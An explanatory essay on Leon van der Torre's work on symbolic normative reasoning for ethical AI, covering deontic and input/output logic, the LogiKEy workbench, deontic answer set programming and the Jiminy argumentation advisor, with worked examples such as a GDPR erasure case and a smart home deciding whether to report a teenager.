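# Leon van der Torre on symbolic normative reasoning as a route to ethical AI

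## What does Leon van der Torre propose for ethical AI?

Leon van der Torre, a computer scientist at the University of Luxembourg, studies how machines can reason about rules. For ethical AI, he proposes that people write down the rules for an autonomous system, such as a self-driving car or a household robot, in a form that software can reason with. The system should then check its intended actions against those rules before it acts. In *Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) "defend the need for explicit ethico-legal governance of intelligent autonomous systems". Training on examples may well produce a system that behaves acceptably, but it does not produce explicit, written rules that a user, a lawyer or an engineer could read and dispute.

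Van der Torre has held his chair in Luxembourg since 2006 and, according to the University of Luxembourg's profile *Leon VAN DER TORRE* (2024), has edited five handbooks on normative reasoning, argumentation and multi-agent systems. The biographical note to van der Torre (2025), *The A-BDI Metamodel for Human-Level AI*, names him as a founder of input/output logic, which treats norms as rules that turn facts into obligations, and of the BOID architecture, a design for agents whose beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can conflict. It also names him as a founder of a game-theoretic approach to normative multi-agent systems and of LogiKEy, the framework that the 2019 paper introduces. Nearly all of this is joint work. For instance, he developed input/output logic with the logician David Makinson.

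### Norms, deontic logic and argumentation

Suppose a smart speaker in a family's home finds a threat while collecting data about the people around it. Pardo, van der Torre and Yu, in *Advanced Intelligent Systems and Reasoning*, use this case to show how several stakeholders can have a claim on one device. Stakeholders are people or institutions whom the device's behaviour affects, and whose norms it therefore takes into account. The human users hold that a device that collects data must protect privacy, and that a device that finds a threat must report it. The manufacturer holds that a device that finds a threat must collect data without permission. Under the law, a business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation.

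Each of these is a norm, a rule about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden under stated conditions. The norms from one source make up a normative system, so the speaker is subject to three. Pardo and colleagues distinguish regulative norms, which impose duties, from permissive norms, which they treat as exceptions to duties. Constitutive norms define what counts as what. In the example, a manufacturer registered in Norway counts as a business in Norway. This norm imposes no duty itself, but the GDPR duty would not apply without it.

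Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, in which Op means "p is obligatory". In the standard system, p is forbidden when O¬p holds (it is obligatory that not-p) and permitted otherwise. One axiom, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), prevents anything from being both obligatory and forbidden. Under another, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), if p is obligatory and it is obligatory that p implies q, then q is also obligatory.

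Let p mean that the speaker protects privacy and c that it collects data without permission, and suppose it is a general law that c rules out p. The logic then yields O(c → ¬p). The manufacturer's norm gives Oc, and hence O¬p, while the users' norm gives Op. The first axiom forbids having both O¬p and Op, so the theory is contradictory, and in classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence. An ordinary disagreement between two stakeholders can therefore make the standard system useless if both norms are written as plain obligations.

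Van der Torre has spent much of his career on logics that handle norms better. Some of them use a conditional operator, O(p/q), which means "p ought to be the case, given q". It can express a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies once another obligation has been broken. For example, if the speaker has recorded somebody without permission, it ought to erase the recording. Input/output logic does not treat norms as true or false. It represents a norm as a pair (a, b), meaning "if a then b", and determines which obligations follow from given facts. If the input is "the device finds a threat", the users' second norm gives the output "report the threat".

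On his web page, van der Torre characterises intelligent systems by their potential for social interaction as much as by their individual reasoning. The notion of a normative multi-agent system reflects this. It is a group of agents under explicit norms, where the agents can decide whether to follow a norm and the normative system specifies how far they may change the norms. A family, its speaker and the manufacturer's servers would make up a small one. The family might be free to relax its own rule about reporting threats but not to relax the GDPR. Because agents can break norms, the logic has to handle violations as normal events.

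Formal argumentation, the fourth idea, is a method for reasoning with rules that clash. It runs in stages, which Pardo and colleagues describe as a pipeline:

1. Facts and rules combine into arguments. "The speaker collects data, so it must protect privacy" is one, and "the speaker has found a threat, so it must collect data without permission" is another.
2. The method records which arguments attack which. These two attack each other.
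3. A definition of acceptance picks out the extensions, the sets of arguments that a reasoner can accept together.
4. The conclusions of the accepted arguments are the result.

Standard deontic logic failed on the speaker case, but Pardo and colleagues obtain two consistent sets of obligations from the stakeholders' norms. The speaker either protects privacy and complies with the GDPR, or reports the threat and collects data without permission. The method does not yet choose between these options. That is the task of Jiminy, an advisory component that van der Torre designed with Beishui Liao, Pere Pardo and Marija Slavkovik.

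### A check between the plan and the action

The LogiKEy paper places this kind of reasoning between a machine's planning and its actions. One component, the planner, suggests an action. A second component, the ethical reasoner, receives the suggestion together with pointers to the relevant data and a set of encoded ethical and legal norms. It checks whether the action complies with the norms and returns a verdict with an explanation before the system acts.

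In the speaker's case, the planner might suggest sending a recording to the manufacturer. The ethical reasoner would need as input the facts that the recording contains personal data, that nobody gave permission, and that the manufacturer is registered in Norway. From these facts and the norms, it could derive that sending the recording is forbidden and list the norms it used. Benzmüller and colleagues have a similar application in mind, a smart home that processes personal data around the clock and checks its own compliance with the GDPR.

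The design does not depend on how the planner arrives at its suggestion. Benzmüller and colleagues allow the planner to be symbolic, meaning that it manipulates explicit statements by explicit rules, or sub-symbolic, like a neural network, or a mixture. A large language model could fill the role. The proposal therefore does not require a wholly symbolic AI, and objections to symbolic AI as a general route to intelligence mostly do not apply to it. Ideally, Benzmüller and colleagues write, the planner already has solid ethical competence of its own, so that the system does not rely on the ethical reasoner's explicit check alone.

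How much protection the layer gives depends on two details. The proposal requires the check "at least" for the actions considered most critical, so something or someone must first identify those actions, and any that are missed go through unchecked. The ethical reasoner also needs a description of each action in the vocabulary of its norms, and a neural planner does not naturally produce descriptions such as "this is personal data and nobody consented". If the component that supplies these facts gets them wrong, the reasoner will draw a valid conclusion from a false premise. The paper sets the details of the architecture aside as unimportant for its purpose, which is reasonable in a paper about logic, but an engineer would have to settle both points before relying on the check.

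### What the explicit layer should deliver

Yu and van der Torre (2025), in *The A-BDI Metamodel for Human-Level AI*, write that data-driven technologies often struggle with transparency and accountability, especially when decisions have legal or ethical consequences. The LogiKEy paper promises transparency and accountability, and adds that explicit norms make a system's behaviour easier to verify. A system could have one of these benefits without the others.

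Transparency here means that an affected person can learn why the system did or refused something. Van der Torre co-organised a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, and its report, *Normative Reasoning for AI* (Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues, 2023), lists typical questions, such as why someone should do one thing rather than another, or why one normative system forbids what another allows. The seminar called the answers deontic explanations. In a talk there, Joris Hulstijn and van der Torre analysed such an explanation as an answer to a why-question relative to a normative system.

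An answer of this kind can be built from a proof, which may be either a formal derivation that another program can verify or an account that a user can follow. Benzmüller and colleagues concede that most tools that output proofs give only the formal derivation, though they report that their own approach has produced both. Transparency needs the readable account. Even that account explains only the verdict, so it can show the family why the speaker did not send the recording, but not why a neural network planned to send it.

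The firmest of the claims is that symbolic norms can be checked. Once norms are written as formulas, a computer can test whether they contradict each other and what follows from them, and LogiKEy is a workbench for such tests. Before deployment, van der Torre and his coauthors would give the ethical reasoner example queries to see whether it responds as expected and fast enough. The results apply to the machine in use only if no critical action can bypass the check and the formulas capture what the law or moral theory means, which is hard when the original wording is vague.

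Accountability requires the most from outside the software. A trace of the reasoning can record that the speaker kept silent because of a particular norm from the manufacturer. Somebody must then answer for that norm and for the facts the system took as given, and the person harmed needs a way to contest the outcome. Yu and van der Torre mention two legal safeguards, a right to an explanation and a right to challenge an automated decision, and argue that formal argumentation can help make them workable. It seems right that the logic can help by showing where to direct a complaint, but a court, a regulator or a company's own procedure still has to receive it.

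### The research programme

Pardo and colleagues divide the remaining work into standardisation, experimentation and explanation. For standardisation they turn to answer set programming, an established technique in which a programmer states rules and a solver finds the consistent solutions. Pedro Cabalar, Agata Ciabattoni and van der Torre extended it with statements of the form "p is obligatory" and "p is forbidden", without raising its computational complexity. They distinguish both from the plain statement p, since a duty may go unfulfilled. Pardo and colleagues use LogiKEy for experimentation and formal argumentation for explanation.

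The plan is to combine these in a platform for studies with human users. A logic engine would work out what the norms require, and a chatbot built on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) would put the result into ordinary language. The paper describes planned work. It lists many possible uses, from health care to computational creativity, but gives little evidence for any of them.

By 2025, Yu and van der Torre were distinguishing argumentation as inference, which means drawing conclusions from conflicting information, from argumentation as dialogue and as balancing. In their example of a child custody case, a judge draws conclusions from the law and the facts (inference), hears the parties answer one another (dialogue), and weighs the child's wish to live with her mother against, say, the father's wealth (balancing). They write that the field has mostly studied inference and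 that its future lies with dialogue and balancing, partly because chatbots have made conversation between people and machines so important. This is a notable shift in emphasis for a programme rooted in logic. Weighing reasons requires numbers or priorities that someone has to supply.

Van der Torre described his aims in plainer terms in an interview that the Luxembourg National Research Fund (FNR) published in 2025. The interview appeared in *25 examples of research with impact*, a series featuring researchers with significant FNR funding, and the fund has long paid for his research. The interview is therefore a good source for his views but not for how well the work has succeeded.

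Van der Torre compared normative multi-agent systems to a legal system, which poses three problems. Agents have to follow the rules, which he calls compliance checking. Monitors, like the police, have to check whether agents do so. And somebody has to make the rules. He said the first two problems get a lot of attention, while generating and testing norms gets much less, although he considers it "the most complicated part of the picture". Among his own systems, the ethical reasoner in the LogiKEy paper does compliance checking. Jiminy, which he described as an "ethical governor", reconciles norms that stakeholders already hold. LogiKEy, in his words "a kind of sandboxing", addresses part of the third problem by letting people test new norms before they adopt them, but it does not generate those norms.

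In the same interview he expected AI to develop from interaction, which chatbots already managed, to reasoning, which was starting to happen. Next would come agency, in which systems take actions, and finally collective reasoning, in which agents work together and build organisations. He thought these breakthroughs could come within five to ten years. Agency, at least, has come sooner. As of late 2026, AI models act as agents, alone and in large teams. This makes the neglected third problem more pressing, since agents that work together need shared rules.

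He gave no estimate of the danger from advanced AI. His closest comment was about science fiction. He said that people used to imagine machines taking over the world but now hope machines can help save it, and that what we build should serve humanity and not control it.

Europe moved from data protection to rules for digital markets and services, and then to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Van der Torre found the process difficult because lawyers and computer scientists look at AI so differently. In the interview, he said he expects a new AI Act within ten years, by about 2035, and would like to contribute to it. Anyone who had encoded the current Act for an ethical reasoner would then have to revise the encoding, but might not have to retrain the underlying planner.

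## How can a machine prove that an action breaks a rule, and does the method scale?

To prove that an action breaks a rule, a machine needs the rule as a formula, a description of the action, and a logic that determines what follows from the two. Choosing the logic is harder than it looks, because it has to keep working after somebody has broken a rule. Benzmüller and colleagues demonstrate this in the LogiKEy paper with an example built on the GDPR. A company holds personal data about a European called Peter, and four statements describe its position:

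1. The company must process the data lawfully, for example with Peter's consent.
2. If it has processed the data unlawfully, it must erase the data.
3. If it processes the data lawfully, it must keep the data.
4. It has processed the data unlawfully.

The first two norms come from the GDPR. The third comes from another source, such as the company's agreement with its customer, and the fourth statement is a fact. A human reader can easily conclude that the company broke the first norm and so must erase the data. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation. Legislation needs such obligations because much of it concerns what to do once something has gone wrong.

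### Why standard deontic logic fails

Let l mean "the company processes the data lawfully" and e mean "the company erases the data". In standard deontic logic the four statements become:

- Ol
- ¬l → Oe
- O(l → ¬e)
- ¬l

With the two axioms introduced earlier, O(p → q) → (Op → Oq), called K, and ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), called D, the contradiction takes four steps:

1. From ¬l and ¬l → Oe it follows that Oe. The company must erase the data.
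2. Putting l for p and ¬e for q in axiom K gives O(l → ¬e) → (Ol → O¬e).
3. Since O(l → ¬e) and Ol are both given, O¬e follows. The company must not erase the data.
4. Axiom D rules out having Oe and O¬e together, so the statements contradict each other.

Benzmüller and colleagues ran the example in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, or program that checks every step of a proof. It can also run automated theorem provers, which search for proofs, and a model finder called Nitpick, which searches for a situation in which all the given statements are true. Nitpick found none, which proves little by itself because it searches only finite models, but a prover derived the contradiction within a few milliseconds, which is conclusive. Because everything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the provers also derived that somebody ought to kill a woman called Mary, whom none of the norms mention.

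An obvious repair is to write the second and third norms in the same form. If the second becomes O(¬l → e), it already follows from Ol, so it adds nothing, and the machine can derive only that the company must keep the data. If instead the third becomes l → O¬e, it is true merely because l is false, and the logic now implies that the company should process the data lawfully and then erase it, the opposite of what the agreement requires. The philosopher R. M. Chisholm first pointed out the problem in 1963, and it is the main reason deontic logicians moved to other systems.

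### Ranking worlds from best to worst

One of these is system E, by the logician Lennart Åqvist. It uses possible worlds (complete descriptions of how things might be) and a relation that ranks some worlds as at least as good as others. The conditional obligation O(q/p), "q is obligatory, given p", holds when q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. A world is one of the best if it is at least as good as every other world where p is true.

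The three norms become O(l/⊤), O(e/¬l) and O(¬e/l), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds. The ranking below satisfies all three. It is an illustration and does not come from the LogiKEy paper.

| Rank | Processing | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | lawful | kept |
| 2 | lawful | erased |
| 3 | unlawful | erased |
| 4 (worst) | unlawful | kept |

The best of the four worlds has lawful processing, so O(l/⊤) holds. The better of the two unlawful worlds has the data erased, which gives O(e/¬l), and the better of the two lawful worlds has the data kept, which gives O(¬e/l). If nobody kills Mary in any of these worlds, there is no duty to kill her, whatever the company has done.

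The duty to erase holds only if the processing was unlawful. The unconditional O(e/⊤) is false because the company keeps the data in the best of all the worlds. It is false even if the actual world is the fourth, where the company has broken the law and not yet erased anything. So in system E, plain "erase" does not follow from "erase, given unlawful processing" and "the processing was unlawful". A program that uses system E has to include the known facts in the condition of its query.

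With the norms in this form, Nitpick found a model, so they are consistent. The provers ran out of time trying to derive a contradiction, and Nitpick produced a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary. Benzmüller and colleagues did not report testing whether system E yields the company's duty to erase the data, the question that matters most to Peter. However, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre note in *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure* that the same norms do yield this duty in a conditional logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, and they obtain it again in input/output logic, which their group prefers.

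### Detaching duties from explicit rules

David Makinson and van der Torre introduced this approach in *Input/output logics* (2000). They explain in *What is Input/Output Logic?* (2007) that part of the motivation is philosophical, since norms are neither true nor false, yet standard deontic logic gives "it is obligatory that p" a truth value. Input/output logic keeps the norms outside the logic, as a set G of pairs (a, x), and uses ordinary logic only to prepare the input facts and unpack the resulting obligations.

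The simplest operation is out₁(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A))), where A is the set of known facts and Cn(A) is everything that follows from A in classical logic. It works from the inside outwards:

1. Cn(A) expands the facts to all their consequences.
2. G(Cn(A)) collects x for every pair (a, x) whose condition a is among those consequences.
3. The outer Cn adds everything that follows from the collected obligations.

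Given only the two GDPR norms, (⊤, l) and (¬l, e), and the fact ¬l, the operation out₁ collects l and e because both norms' conditions are met. The company was obliged to process the data lawfully, which it failed to do, and it is obliged to erase them. The fact ¬l does not contradict the obligation l in the output, because out₁ does not copy facts there. Adding the third norm, (l, ¬e), does not change the output, since l does not follow from the facts. In the group's experiment with all three norms, two automated provers derived the duty to erase within milliseconds, and Nitpick found counterexamples to the two other queries, as intended. However, the encoding was an approximation that combined at most three facts at a time.

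The good result depends on the choice of operation. Makinson and van der Torre also define reusable output, which feeds obligations back in as if they were facts. This is useful when one duty triggers another, but in the data example it makes everything follow once more, because the obligation l becomes an input alongside the fact ¬l. They propose discarding norms, but no more than necessary, until the output is consistent with the facts. Here that means setting aside "process lawfully", which the company can no longer obey, and keeping the duty to erase.

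A weakness of this remedy is that its answer can depend on how a rule is divided into norms. Suppose a cottage may have neither a fence nor a dog, but an owner who keeps a dog anyway must put up a fence and a warning sign. The owner has a dog. If the ban on fences and dogs is a single norm, the method drops it and requires a fence and a sign. If an encoder splits the ban into "no fence" and "no dog", the method returns two conflicting answers, one requiring a fence and a sign and the other forbidding a fence. The two encodings mean the same thing in ordinary English. Makinson and van der Torre raise this issue and ask whether it is a virtue or a vice. For a compliance check it looks like a vice, since two competent lawyers could encode the same sentence differently and get different verdicts.

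### One workbench for many logics

Since no single deontic logic suits every purpose, Benzmüller and colleagues designed LogiKEy so that users can swap the logic as well as the norms. The first of its three layers holds logics and combinations of logics, the second holds ethical and legal theories written in them, and the third holds applications, such as an ethical reasoner in a smart home. Developers may have to return to a lower layer to fix a problem that appears in a higher one. The data protection case is a small example, since the norms were reasonable and the fault was in the underlying logic.

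Swapping one logic for another is easy because all of them are encoded in one very expressive language, higher-order logic. First-order logic can generalise over things, such as people and data, while higher-order logic can also generalise over properties and functions. A proposition like "the company erases the data" can then stand for the set of worlds in which it is true, and "obligatory, given" becomes a function on such sets. Åqvist's rule about the best p-worlds fits in a single line of code, and the whole of system E takes about thirty. Existing provers for higher-order logic can run on this code directly, so nobody has to write a new prover for each new logic.

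A translation could be wrong, so each one needs a proof that it is faithful. For system E, Benzmüller, Ali Farjami and Parent proved that a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. A proof on paper does not rule out bugs in the code, so the LogiKEy method also calls for benchmark tests. In 2019 the group knew of no other implementation of these conditional logics that went beyond propositional logic, so it could not compare its provers with others.

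### From three norms to a moral theory

In the most ambitious case study in the LogiKEy paper, David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller formalised an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose Principle of Generic Consistency is a relative of the golden rule. Gewirth argues that an agent who acts for some purpose must regard that purpose as good. The agent needs freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose, so it must regard them as necessary goods. Gewirth concludes that the agent has a right to them, and that every other agent has the same right.

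Isabelle/HOL verified the derivation, and the provers helped find and fix some minor flaws in Gewirth's reasoning. This is good evidence that the tools can go beyond toy problems in one respect, the richness of the language, because the argument combines obligation, possibility, the agent's own perspective and generalisation over properties.

A verified derivation shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, axioms and definitions, but not that any of these are true. Critics of Gewirth can ask why my needing something should oblige you not to interfere with it. The formal version uses an additional axiom about interference to make that step, and a critic can reject the axiom. The formalisation still helps by showing critics exactly which assumption they need to dispute. A prover can also expose premises that cannot all be true, though consistent premises may still be false. The prover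 LEO-II, for example, found a previously unnoticed inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

In *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, Lawniczak (2025), working with Benzmüller, examined the Act to find out what a logic would have to express, then tried out part of it in LogiKEy. Besides duties, prohibitions and permissions, the Act refers to what particular parties must do, what they believe, the order in which things must happen, exceptions, and matters of degree, often in the same sentence.

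The simpler parts worked. Lawniczak encoded some of the prohibited practices in Article 5, and the provers correctly derived that an example system was forbidden. When she left out one of the facts, Nitpick correctly found a counterexample. She also encoded a contrary-to-duty case, in which providers must ensure that high-risk AI systems comply with the Act and must act if a system does not comply. The tools gave the right answers here too. But the legal duty to act applies to a provider who considers, or has reason to consider, that the system does not comply, and the encoding left out the provider's beliefs. Under the encoded norm, a provider who failed to act would be in breach even with no reason to suspect a fault.

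Duties that belong to a particular party were harder. Lawniczak first tried a logic of agency and time, which can express that an agent sees to it that something is the case. Most of its axioms could be proved, but Nitpick found no model, presumably because the logic has only infinite ones. She then added agents to Carmo and Jones's logic in two ways. For one version Nitpick found models with at most two possible worlds, and for the other it found none with more than one. A single world cannot represent a difference between what is the case and what ought to be. These are early experiments, but regulations ordinarily specify who must do what and by when, and the existing tools handled such duties poorly.

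### How much computation does it take?

Higher-order logic is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can determine in finite time, for every formula, whether it is valid. Isabelle's provers had a limit of twenty seconds in the data protection example, and a prover that reaches its limit has neither proved nor refuted the claim. If a device waits for a verdict before it acts, its designers have to decide in advance whether it should go ahead or stop when this happens.

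Benzmüller and colleagues reply that many useful problems lie in decidable parts of higher-order logic. System E, for example, is decidable in its propositional form, and the provers pass suitable problems to specialised solvers. The researchers also point out that the provers keep improving, and that LogiKEy benefits without extra work. Both replies are fair, but neither covers a case they report themselves, in which the tools stopped responding. A student, Paul Meder, had encoded another logic of agency and time that requires infinite models, and the model finders in Isabelle search only finite ones. Faster hardware will not fix this problem, which needs a different tool or a different logic.

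Benzmüller and colleagues also offer little evidence of speed. Their data protection example has three norms, two pieces of data and two people, and a prover that handles it in milliseconds might take far longer on a whole statute. They call the example only a first step in the assessment and want libraries of harder benchmarks.

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2024) raises a more general objection. *On the computational complexity of ethics* examines how the work of solving the problems posed by the main ethical theories grows with the size of those problems. He compares them with choosing the best salad when any combination of ingredients may taste better or worse than its parts. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and trying them all at one a second would take about 34 years. Most of the ethical problems he studied are intractable, meaning that no algorithm solves them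 in polynomial time, and he concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

Part of this analysis relies on the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP (roughly, that for some problems, finding a solution is much harder than checking one).

The conclusion is less damaging to van der Torre's proposal than it sounds, because Stenseke's perfect machine has to find the best action, while the ethical reasoner only has to judge one action that a planner has already suggested. This avoids the search through all combinations, but not the difficulty of logical inference, which Stenseke lists among the sources of intractability.

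The difficulty of that inference depends on the logic. In *On the Complexity of Input/Output Logic*, Sun and Robaldo found that the main decision problems of input/output logic are intractable in the worst case, assuming the usual conjectures hold. They also found that these problems are probably easier than those of standard modal logics, which include standard deontic logic.

Deontic answer set programming takes the opposite approach to LogiKEy, giving up expressive power to get efficient, standard tools. Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*, treat duties and prohibitions as basic statements, so an ordinary solver can process them like any others. They replace axiom D with a weaker rule, which allows something to be both obligatory and forbidden only if the program already contains information about whether it is the case. Suppose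 a cottage must have no fence, but a cottage by the sea must have one. If the program has no information about whether a seaside cottage has a fence, the norms create a dilemma and the program has no solution. Once the program includes the fact that the owner has built a fence, one of the norms has been broken, and the program can work out what follows, for instance that the fence must be white.

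Translating such a program into an ordinary one takes time proportional to its length, so the complexity stays the same. Deciding whether a program has a solution is NP-complete if no rule has a disjunction as its conclusion, and harder otherwise. By Stenseke's standard, even the simpler case is therefore intractable if P ≠ NP. The practical argument for this approach is that solvers for answer set programming are mature and widely used. Cabalar and Moar later built on it in *deolingo*, which presents a working system, and *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues, 2025) extends it to norms over time, where model finding in Isabelle failed.

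The trade-off is a loss of precision about compound duties. In this logic, "a or b is obligatory" means the same as "a is obligatory or b is obligatory". Under Article 20 of the AI Act, a provider whose system does not comply must correct it, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. This is one duty that can be met in several ways. If an engineer encodes it directly, the result is a set of alternative solutions, each with a duty to do one particular thing. In the solution that requires a recall, a provider who had corrected the fault would not have fulfilled the duty. An engineer who notices the problem can work around it by introducing a single new statement, "the provider takes corrective action", with a rule for each way of making it true.

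## What should the machine do when norms conflict, and who specifies them?

Letting one stakeholder decide is the simplest way to settle disagreements about what a machine should do, but *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) rejects this policy because the resulting rules would favour that stakeholder and neglect the others. For example, a company could build a device that reports every offence its owner commits, but hardly anyone would buy it. Even a single person wants different things in different roles. As pedestrians, people prefer cars that would sacrifice one passenger to save several people on the street, but as buyers they would rather not choose such a car.

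Liao and colleagues also reject majority rule. They argue briefly that stakeholders may follow different ethical theories or none, and that a yes-or-no vote leaves out their reasons. There is a good case for keeping the reasons, because an objection based on a factual error can be rejected once the error is found, while a vote based on the same error would still count.

Jiminy builds arguments from each stakeholder's norms only in hard cases. If a hospital's control system detects smoke and every stakeholder's norms recommend sounding the fire alarm, Jiminy returns that recommendation.

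### Attack, defence and preferred extensions

To pick out extensions, Jiminy relies on definitions that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published in 1995:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no argument in it attacks another.
- A set defends an argument if, whenever something attacks that argument, a member of the set attacks the attacker.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
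- A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.

Informally, a preferred extension is a position that can answer every recorded objection and to which no further arguments can be added. If arguments P and Q attack each other, {P} and {Q} are both preferred extensions, and the definitions give no basis for choosing between them. If R also attacks Q, and nothing attacks R, the only preferred extension is {P, R}.

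A more cautious alternative, the grounded extension, starts from the arguments that nothing attacks and adds only what these defend. It always gives exactly one answer, but that answer is the empty set when P and Q merely attack each other. Liao and colleagues use preferred extensions in their examples because the grounded extension too easily leads to no recommendation.

### The house and the teenager

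*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019), the first Jiminy paper, gives the example of a family home with cameras and air-quality sensors. The house detects that a teenager is smoking marijuana, which is illegal there. It can do nothing, alert only the adults, or alert the police as well. The stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, and five arguments bear on the choice.

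| Argument | Source | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, so the house should alert the parents, and once they know it should not alert the police | B |
| B | Law | A minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, so the house should alert the police | A, C |
| C | Manufacturer | The company should do good to its customers, so its products should not report them to the police unless the law requires it | B |
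| D | Child | If the marijuana is for medical use, smoking it does not count as illegal behaviour | B |
| E | Observation | The marijuana is for recreational use | D |

Nothing attacks E, so it belongs to every preferred extension. E attacks D, which has no defender, so no preferred extension contains D. The remaining conflict is between B and the pair A and C, which both attack B but do not attack each other. The preferred extensions are therefore {B, E}, in which the house alerts the police, and {A, C, E}, in which it does not.

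The manufacturer's norm makes an exception for reports that the law requires, and the law requires one here, so C arguably should not attack B in the encoding. Removing that attack would not change the extensions, because A still attacks B.

To choose between the extensions, the paper attaches values to the norms. The arguments in {B, E} promote legality and health. Those in {A, C, E} promote responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. E is an observation and carries no values. The paper assumes that legality ranks highest, followed in order by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health.

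A ranking of single values does not yet say which set of values is better, so the paper considers two principles for comparing a set V with a set W:

- Under the democratic principle, V is at least as good as W if, for every value in W, V contains one that ranks at least as high.
- Under the elitist principle, V is at least as good as W if some value in W ranks no higher than any value in V.

The democratic principle selects {B, E} because legality ranks above every value on the other side, so the house calls the police. The elitist principle leaves a tie because both sides include health, the lowest-ranked value.

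When the values are ranked in a single order, as they are here, the democratic principle amounts to comparing the highest value on each side, and the elitist principle to comparing the lowest. Despite its name, the democratic principle ignores how many parties are on each side. The family and the manufacturer both argue against calling the police, so a majority vote would go two to one against it, but the law prevails because legality ranks highest.

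Two changes to the example, neither of them from the paper, show what the verdict depends on. First, if the house has no evidence of recreational use, argument E disappears. Nothing then attacks D, which defends A and C by attacking B. The only preferred extension is {A, C, D}, so the house does not alert the police, however the values are ranked. Because the paper treats medical use as an assumption that stands until an observation refutes it, a lack of evidence favours the teenager.

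If E is restored and autonomy moves to the top of the ranking, above legality, the two original extensions return, but autonomy outranks both values behind {B, E}. The democratic principle therefore selects {A, C, E}, and again the house does not alert the police. The elitist principle still gives a tie. This time the facts are the same as in the paper, and only somebody's preference has changed.

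### Priorities as a last resort

In the 2023 version, Jiminy ranks stakeholders according to the context, and only when everything else has failed. It no longer ranks values. Liao and colleagues decided against a fixed order of values or stakeholders because people may not agree on one.

Their example is the smart speaker that finds a threat, with one norm added to those described earlier: the law requires the device to comply with the law in general. Jiminy first considers each stakeholder separately. The law demands compliance and the manufacturer demands data collection without permission. The users want both privacy and a report of the threat, but in the paper's encoding privacy attacks reporting and not the reverse, so privacy wins. The demands of the three stakeholders clash, and Jiminy moves on to three further stages:

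1. It relates the stakeholders' arguments by putting them all into one graph. There are two preferred extensions: the speaker either collects data without permission and reports the threat, or protects privacy. The duty to comply with the law is in neither. The manufacturer's argument attacks it, and the only argument that could answer the manufacturer, the one for privacy, attacks it too.
2. It combines the normative systems, so that a single argument can use norms from several stakeholders. The manufacturer's norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business there now triggers the law's norm about the GDPR. The new argument attacks data collection without permission, which brings the duty to comply with the law back into play. There are now three options: comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat, collect data without permission and report the threat, or comply with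 the GDPR and protect privacy.
3. It applies its own rules about priority. Because the speaker collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer, and because it has found a threat, the law outranks the users. (Without a threat, the users would outrank the law.) These rules remove some attacks and reverse others, and only one extension survives. The speaker should comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat.

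In this example the second stage makes matters worse, but it can also help. Liao and colleagues give a variant in which the law, instead of imposing the GDPR, permits businesses in Norway not to protect privacy. The permission creates an exception, so the argument for privacy fails. The speaker should comply with the law and report the threat, and there is no need to rank the stakeholders.

The original result is a little odd, since the speaker complies with a data protection law but gives up protecting privacy. It follows from the paper's list of conflicts, in which complying with the law rules out protecting privacy but complying with the GDPR does not. All stakeholders share this list, so none can dispute it by submitting different norms. Whoever writes the list therefore has a good deal of influence over the verdict.

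The number of candidate extensions can grow exponentially from one stage to the next. For urgent decisions, such as those of a self-driving car, Liao and colleagues suggest that Jiminy work through the stages until a deadline and then return the best recommendation so far. In the speaker example, however, stopping after the first of the three stages would leave Jiminy with two options, both of which the full procedure discards.

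### Reading an explanation off the graph

Jiminy explains a recommendation by finding an argument for it and tracing why each attacker of that argument failed. In the house example, Liao and colleagues first derive the duty to alert the police from the observation and the two legal norms. They add that {B, E} won under the democratic principle. Then they explain why B's attackers fail. D fails because E stands, and A and C fail because B stands.

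The part about A and C is circular, because it uses their failure to explain why B stands and uses B to explain why they fail. The same graph would also support the opposite outcome, in which A and C stand because B fails. The ranking of legality decides between the two, so an explanation that omits the ranking omits the real reason. Liao and colleagues suggest presenting the losing options as well, since people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The family would then learn that, because its settings rank legality above responsibility and autonomy, the house called the police instead of leaving the matter to the family.

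The speaker's explanation avoids circularity. The duty to report the threat stands because its only attacker, the argument for privacy, fails. That argument fails because the duty to comply with the law stands, and this duty has no attackers left once Jiminy ranks the law above the users and the manufacturer. The explanation therefore rests on two priority rules, and an unhappy user would want to know who wrote them.

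### Who supplies the values and priorities?

In both versions, someone outside the system specifies the priorities. The 2019 paper suggests that users could rank the values themselves when a system is not critical, and that certification authorities would provide values and priorities when they approve a system for the market. The 2023 paper takes the priority rules as given and says only that their source depends on the domain.

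The 2019 paper lists how to choose a ranking as an open challenge and suggests that settling it may require another layer of argumentation. If the arguments about the ranking in that layer also attack each other symmetrically, something further has to break the tie.

Jiminy thus makes a value choice visible. The family can see exactly which preference led to the police visit, and an auditor could compare it with the settings of other houses. But the graph contains no reason for ranking legality above responsibility. That reason would have to come from moral argument, or from the authority of whoever made the choice, such as a parliament or a user who agreed to it. Visibility still matters a lot, because people cannot contest a ranking they do not know about. But it leaves open where good norms come from, a question van der Torre himself considers neglected.

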